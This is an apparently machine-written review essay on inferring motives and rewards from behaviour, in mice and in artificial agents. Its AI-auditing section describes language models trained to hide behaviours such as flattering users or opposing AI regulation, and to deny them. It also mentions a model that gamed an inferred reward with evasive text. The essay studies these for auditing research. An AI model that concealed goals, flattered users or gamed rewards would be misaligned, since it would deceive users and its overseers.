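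Dopamine also varies between performances of the same syllable, which a single reward per transition cannot represent. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over the reward for each state and action. Matching only average returns cannot distinguish a reward that is always 1 from one that is 0 or 2 with equal probability. Their method therefore compares whole distributions, looking for rewards under which the animal is at least as likely as the model to exceed any given return. A researcher could then compare both the average and the spread of the inferred rewards with those of the dopamine signal. However, some of the spread in a dopamine recording is noise from the equipment.

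### A description or a quantity in the brain

Researchers can interpret an inferred reward function in two ways. On the descriptive reading, it is a compact summary that helps them predict what the animal will do. On the realist reading, something in the brain corresponds to the inferred quantity and helps cause the behaviour.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue for something close to the descriptive reading. They examine a definition under which a mouse has the goal of reaching cheese to the extent that assuming this goal predicts its movements. If the maze has no cheese, every path is equally good, so wandering looks the same as searching for cheese. Even when there is cheese, the goal might be that particular piece, any cheese or relief from hunger. Looking inside the system does not solve this, because the researcher still has to specify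 which goals to look for. They conclude that goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits a system and is not one of its objective properties.

This is a good argument against inferring a motive from a single prediction score, but experiments can still rule out some descriptions of the motive. For example, if a mouse runs just as eagerly to a different food, it was not seeking cheese in particular. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that further distinctions will always remain, but a biologist may need only enough detail to predict the result of the next experiment.

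The descriptive reading requires no brain recordings. The inferred rewards should predict behaviour in new conditions better than a habit model does, preferably with fewer fitted parameters. If two reward functions make the same predictions in all the conditions of interest, the researcher can use either.

Realism also requires that the brain signal match the inferred rewards better than it matches movement or the frequency of each action, and that the researcher choose between equivalent rewards before looking at the signal. The signal should also change with the motive. If dopamine represents the reward for reaching water, the dopamine signal at the port should shrink as the mouse drinks its fill, in step with the inferred reward. Finally, changing the signal should change behaviour as the reward model predicts. The arena experiments come closest to meeting this last requirement, but their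 predictions came from recorded dopamine rather than inferred rewards.

In a combined experiment, researchers could infer rewards from the baseline days, treat each flash of light as an extra reward, and predict how the whole pattern of syllables will change. Suppose a mouse goes from syllable A to B half the time and from B to C half the time, and can reach C only from B. With γ at 0.7, an extra reward of 1 for going from B to C should raise that choice to 73%. An animal that plans ahead should also go from A to B more often, about 61% of the time, because B has become more valuable. If the light simply strengthened the rewarded transition, the choice at A would not change.

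Markowitz and colleagues found little effect on syllables that tended to occur near the target in time, which favours simple strengthening over planning. But a mouse in an open arena can go from most syllables to most others, so even a mouse that plans would have little reason to change what it does before the target. A target that mice usually reach through one particular syllable would be a better test.

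## Trials on artificial agents with known motives

Researchers can rarely check a motive inferred from an animal's behaviour, because they have no independent record of what, for example, a mouse wanted during a night in a maze. With an artificial agent, they can set the motive themselves and test whether an observer can recover it from the agent's behaviour. Tests on simulated animals work this way too, but most of those animals chose actions by the same formula that the inference assumed. A language model or a trained neural network need not follow that formula, so recovering its motive is a harder test of the inference.

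### Thirty-six characters in a dungeon

Starace and Soule (2025), in *Behavioral Inference at Scale*, had one language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text-based dungeon, a grid of 100 rooms with an entrance and an exit. A prompt gave each character one of four motives (wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust, which meant exploring as much as possible) and one of nine belief systems, which here means moral outlooks. These come from the game Dungeons & Dragons and combine good, neutral or evil with lawful, neutral or chaotic. The four motives and nine belief systems make 36 profiles.

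Some rooms held objects that tested motives. A heavy golden idol, for instance, suits a character that wants wealth but slows down one that wants speed. Other rooms held moral dilemmas, such as a corrupt officer offering power over other travellers. The researchers scored how well each character's choices matched its profile and kept only games that scored at least 0.7 out of 1. Further filtering left 10,338 games with about 1.2 million steps. They trained neural networks on 70% of the games, each labelled with the correct profile, and tested them on games the networks had not seen.

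| | Motive | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 4 | 9 |
| Accuracy from guessing | 25% | 11% |
| Best accuracy | 98–100% | 34% |
| Information recovered | 1.95 of 2.00 bits | 0.52 of 3.17 bits |

The networks named the whole profile correctly 34% of the time, about 12 times the rate expected from guessing. Knowing the motive accounts for a factor of four, and the belief system for only a factor of three.

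Starace and Soule attribute the difference to how each trait maps onto actions. A character that wants wealth keeps taking valuable things, but one that helps a stranger may be kind, following a rule or trying to keep a balance. The networks recognised evil outlooks more often (43% on average) than good ones (31%), since few other outlooks lead to betrayal. They recognised chaotic evil characters 59% of the time and lawful neutral ones only 23%.

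This does not establish that motives are generally easier to infer than values. The four motives favour very different actions, while neighbouring moral outlooks overlap so much that the researchers' own scoring sometimes gave them identical marks for the same action. The characters also did not always behave as their profiles required. One chaotic evil character reported a warden's abuse of prisoners to the authorities, yet the action scored 0.9 for matching its profile. Starace and Soule suspect that the language model's safety training kept it from acting in character. The behaviour may therefore never have contained some of the missing information about belief systems.

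### What the classifiers had to go on

The networks scored near-perfectly on motives, but their problem was easier than the one a biologist faces. They learned from thousands of games labelled with the correct motive, and nobody has a comparable set of labelled mouse behaviour. They could also only answer wealth, safety, speed or wanderlust, so they would have misclassified a character with any other motive, such as revenge.

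The record was also unusually revealing. It described the objects and actions in words, and in the last round of the study it included questions the characters asked, such as "Can I tell what that scepter is worth from here?" The networks identified motives about as well in earlier rounds, without the questions. But the characters repeatedly faced choices that the researchers had designed to separate the four motives, and the filter had removed characters that strayed from their profiles.

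Starace and Soule then had three other language models play the same characters and ran the trained networks on the new games without retraining them.

| Model playing the characters | Motive | Belief system |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B (used in training) | 100% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 22% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 64% | 11% |

The networks still recognised wealth in every model's games but largely failed to recognise safety. They labelled 99% of Llama 3.3-70B's games lawful good. A judge that did not know which model had produced each game found Llama 3.3-70B's characters as coherent and faithful as the others, so poor acting was not the cause. But Llama 3.3-70B's questions averaged 40 words, compared with 14 for the original model. The networks had apparently learned how the original model expresses a motive, along with whatever the models have in common. The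 study did not train new networks for each model, and networks trained on suitable examples might identify motives just as easily in the other models' games.

### A known goal and an unknown model of the world

Even an observer who knows an agent's motive may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves this under assumptions that favour the observer. The agent always takes the action it expects to maximise a quantity the observer can measure, and it correctly predicts the effects of every action in the setting where it trained.

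One example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, to maximise the number of patients who recover. Blood pressure has two levels, and 40% of patients are naturally at level 1.

| Patients | Recover on A | Recover on B |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally at level 1 (40%) | 50% | 100% |
| Naturally at level 0 (60%) | 33% | 33% |

Now suppose that every patient also takes a second drug, which sets blood pressure to level 1. Treatment B cured everyone who was at that level naturally, but it may not cure patients who reach it because of the drug, since they may differ in other ways, such as fitness. The AI has never seen these patients at level 1, so its training record does not determine what it believes about them.

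The record does fix the AI's expectations for the 40% who were at level 1 anyway. Among all patients, they contribute a recovery rate of 0.4 under B and 0.2 under A. The remaining 60% could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either treatment. In the worst case for B, the AI believes that B will cure none of them and A will cure all of them:

preference for B over A = 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4

In the worst case for A, the beliefs are the other way round:

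preference for A over B = 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8

Both bounds are negative, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. Two AI systems with the same goal and identical behaviour in training could make opposite choices once the second drug arrives, because the observer does not know what the agent believes about situations it has not met. Potential shaping is not the cause, since the observer already knows the reward.

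An observer can rule out an action if its best case is worse than some alternative's worst case. Suppose that 80% of patients were naturally at level 1 and that the recovery rates at that level stayed the same. Treatment B would then cure at least 80% of all patients, while A could cure at most 60% (40% at level 1 plus all of the other 20%), so the AI would not choose A. In this example, B is certain to cure more patients than A once more than two thirds are naturally at level 1. This inference requires that the agent has already met the new situation often.

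Watching an agent that has learned the effects of its actions in several environments also narrows the bounds. If the agent knows that something about blood pressure will change but not what, the bounds widen to −1 and the observer can't rule anything out.

These are worst cases, and some of the beliefs they allow the AI to hold are odd, such as that B cures everyone who reaches level 1 naturally but no one who reaches it through a drug. An observer who assumed that the route to level 1 makes no difference could predict B with confidence. The behaviour is compatible with either belief, so that assumption would have to come from the observer's view of how the AI thinks.

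### Recovering a training reward

Developers often train a language model to earn higher scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers. Researchers who have the reward model can infer a reward from the trained language model's answers and compare it with the reward model.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small language models to avoid toxic text and then applied maximum-margin IRL. The recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger one. However, the method learned from pairs already sorted into toxic and non-toxic text, the same distinction it was tested on. The recovered rewards also matched the toxicity labels slightly better than the actual training reward did, so a perfect copy of that reward would have scored lower. The test therefore measured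 toxicity detection more than reward recovery.

The same study saved a reward function after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of these functions classified sentences about equally well but assigned very different values, with some mainly penalising toxic text and others mainly rewarding harmless text. The model was trained on only one reward function, so this variety shows only how little the data narrowed down which one it was. Joselowitz and colleagues instead regard the variety as a strength that reflects the range of human preferences.

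Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, made a more direct comparison using five known reward models. They assumed that reward training changes a language model's answers as follows:

P(answer after training) ∝ P(answer before training) × exp(R/β)

R is the reward for the answer, and β measures how strongly the training keeps the model close to its earlier behaviour. For a given β, the change in two answers' relative probabilities therefore gives the difference between their rewards. To estimate R, the researchers trained a network to pick out the trained model's answer when it was mixed with four answers from the untrained model.

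The recovered and true rewards ranked answers similarly, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89, and agreed on which of two answers was better 84–88% of the time. The researchers also trained a fresh copy of the original model on each recovered reward. Another language model preferred the copy's answers to the original trained model's 46–49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

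That second result is weaker evidence about the reward than it seems, because a method that learned directly from the same pairs of answers, without fitting a separate reward function, reached 49.6% in a similar comparison. A method can reproduce behaviour closely without the right reward, and Beigi and colleagues say that they do not need to recover the exact one.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to narrow the range of possible rewards over five rounds of data. A model trained on the average inferred reward after one round learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken, evasive text. Rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as well as the true reward. Training on an inferred reward is therefore a useful check, because training the new agent turns up answers that score highly for the wrong reasons. The narrowing alone is less informative,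 because the range can shrink around a wrong answer if the true reward depends on something the model of rewards leaves out.

All three studies avoided much of the difficulty of inferring an animal's rewards. Bou's group and Beigi's group treated a whole answer as a single choice, so there were no later choices whose value could be confused with the immediate reward. Joselowitz and colleagues described text as a series of choices but fitted and scored their rewards on whole passages. A mouse's turn at a junction matters partly because of where it can go next, so potential shaping can make different rewards fit the same behaviour.

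### Behaviours that nobody listed

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, tested a more open search. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing the regulation of AI, and not to admit it. A second language model investigated each version without knowing the list of behaviours, then made ten guesses. Another language model judged whether any was right.

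The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with its target. The best extra tool, which gave the target many varied pieces of text to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The investigator could find only behaviours that its tests prompted the target to show, so those that appeared in ordinary conversation were much easier to find. With chat alone, it identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts but a tendency to defer to users in only 17. Deference was slightly easier to find when the investigator read summaries of a fixed set of longer test conversations, with 41 successes compared with 37 for animal welfare.

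The results also depended on how the researchers planted a behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator found 83–87% of behaviours in models that had learned from documents describing them. The tool helped much less with models that had learned from examples. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviours carries over to ones that arise naturally.

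These trials come closer to finding an unlisted motive, but their conditions still favour the investigator, which could ask its target anything and needed only one correct guess in ten. A planted behaviour may also not be a motive, because a model could flatter people out of habit without aiming at anything.

### The reward in training and the goal that results

Recovering the training reward may not reveal an agent's motive, because the agent may have learned to pursue something else. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) recounts a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded only for collecting a coin in a video game. In training, reaching the coin coincided with reaching the end of the level. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

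An observer who saw only the training levels could not tell the two goals apart. The answer "the coin" would be right if judged by the training reward but wrong if judged by the agent's later behaviour. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) raises a similar objection to results on the limits of an observer's ability to predict an agent, because those results assume that the agent's goal is given and fixed.

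Bellot and colleagues relaxed this assumption for the medical AI. If the AI pursues its own definition of health, and that definition counts at least 90% of real recoveries as successes, the two bounds fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to real recoveries, both fall to −1.

To establish what an agent learned to pursue, researchers have to separate goals that coincided in training and check that the agent has not just lost its skill. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) did both with simulated mice rewarded for reaching cheese. The mice did well on levels where the cheese was in the corner. On levels where the cheese was elsewhere, the researchers scored the same behaviour once for reaching the cheese and once for reaching the corner. They had never used the corner score in training. When one score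 was low, the other was high, which suggests that mice that missed the cheese could still navigate and were heading for the corner.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a related proposal by Everitt and colleagues to measure an agent's abilities in controlled tasks, work out the best behaviour those abilities allow, and then compare this with what the agent does.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined learned goals more systematically. They trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross. An agent trained on red crosses might value red things, crosses or only red crosses. They trained some agents again with a different object. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

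They then gave each object a score and used the soft-optimal rule to predict choices from the difference between two objects' scores. The scores predicted which object an agent would reach more often in 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, compared with 50% for guessing. The training had not required the agents' choices to be this consistent, since the agents had only learned to reach one object at a time.

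The agents' preferences depended on more than their latest reward, so a researcher who knew only that reward would have missed much about them. Shape generally mattered more than colour, and agents still valued features of their first object after training on the second. When the two objects shared a feature, agents learned to value that feature more and largely ignored the second object's new feature. For example, an agent trained to reach red crosses and then black crosses would value blackness less than if the first object had not been a cross.

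These scores only summarise choices, so there is nothing independent to check them against. They show that agents trained on a known reward can have stable preferences that the reward does not specify. The study used one kind of neural network and one kind of maze, and trained each agent only once, so the dominance of shape over colour may not hold elsewhere.

### Using the results with animals

The clearest lesson for animal research is to test animals when their possible goals are in different places. If a mouse has always found water in the same dead end, its visits could reflect an attraction to the water, the place or a smell there. Moving the water and the smell separately would help distinguish these explanations, as the two-object mazes did for artificial agents. Letting a mouse that already knows the maze try the new arrangement several times would also help distinguish a change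 of goal from a false belief about where things are.

Simulations also support the idea that extra environments help only if they differ enough. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), observing agents under several sets of dynamics offered no advantage when a reward learned under one set worked equally well under all the others. As the dynamics became more diverse, methods that observed agents under only one set increasingly stopped improving.

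Comparing behaviour before and after training could also work with animals, but it would reveal only what the training added. If a mouse was curious both before and after an experimenter taught it where to find water, its curiosity would largely cancel out in the comparison. The method is therefore better suited to studying a new interest in water than to finding a motive the mouse already had.

The success rates on artificial agents do not apply to animals. An accuracy of 98% for four motives in a dungeon is little evidence of how often IRL would identify curiosity in a mouse. The failure with other language models is a reason to test a classifier on new strains and in new laboratories before trusting it. Biologists also cannot train a fresh copy of a mouse on an inferred reward or ask the mouse questions.

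An animal has no exact counterpart to a training reward either. The experimenter's water may shape what a mouse learns, and natural selection shaped what mice find rewarding, but a particular mouse may be pursuing something other than the water or what selection favoured.

Researchers can still run a limited version of these trials with animals by making one motive stronger. One laboratory could withhold water from some mice, food from others and nesting material from a third group, then send only the movement tracks to a second laboratory. The second laboratory would have to say what each group was seeking without a list of possible answers. The first laboratory should also leave some mice undeprived, to show how often the method indicates a strong need where the experimenter created none.
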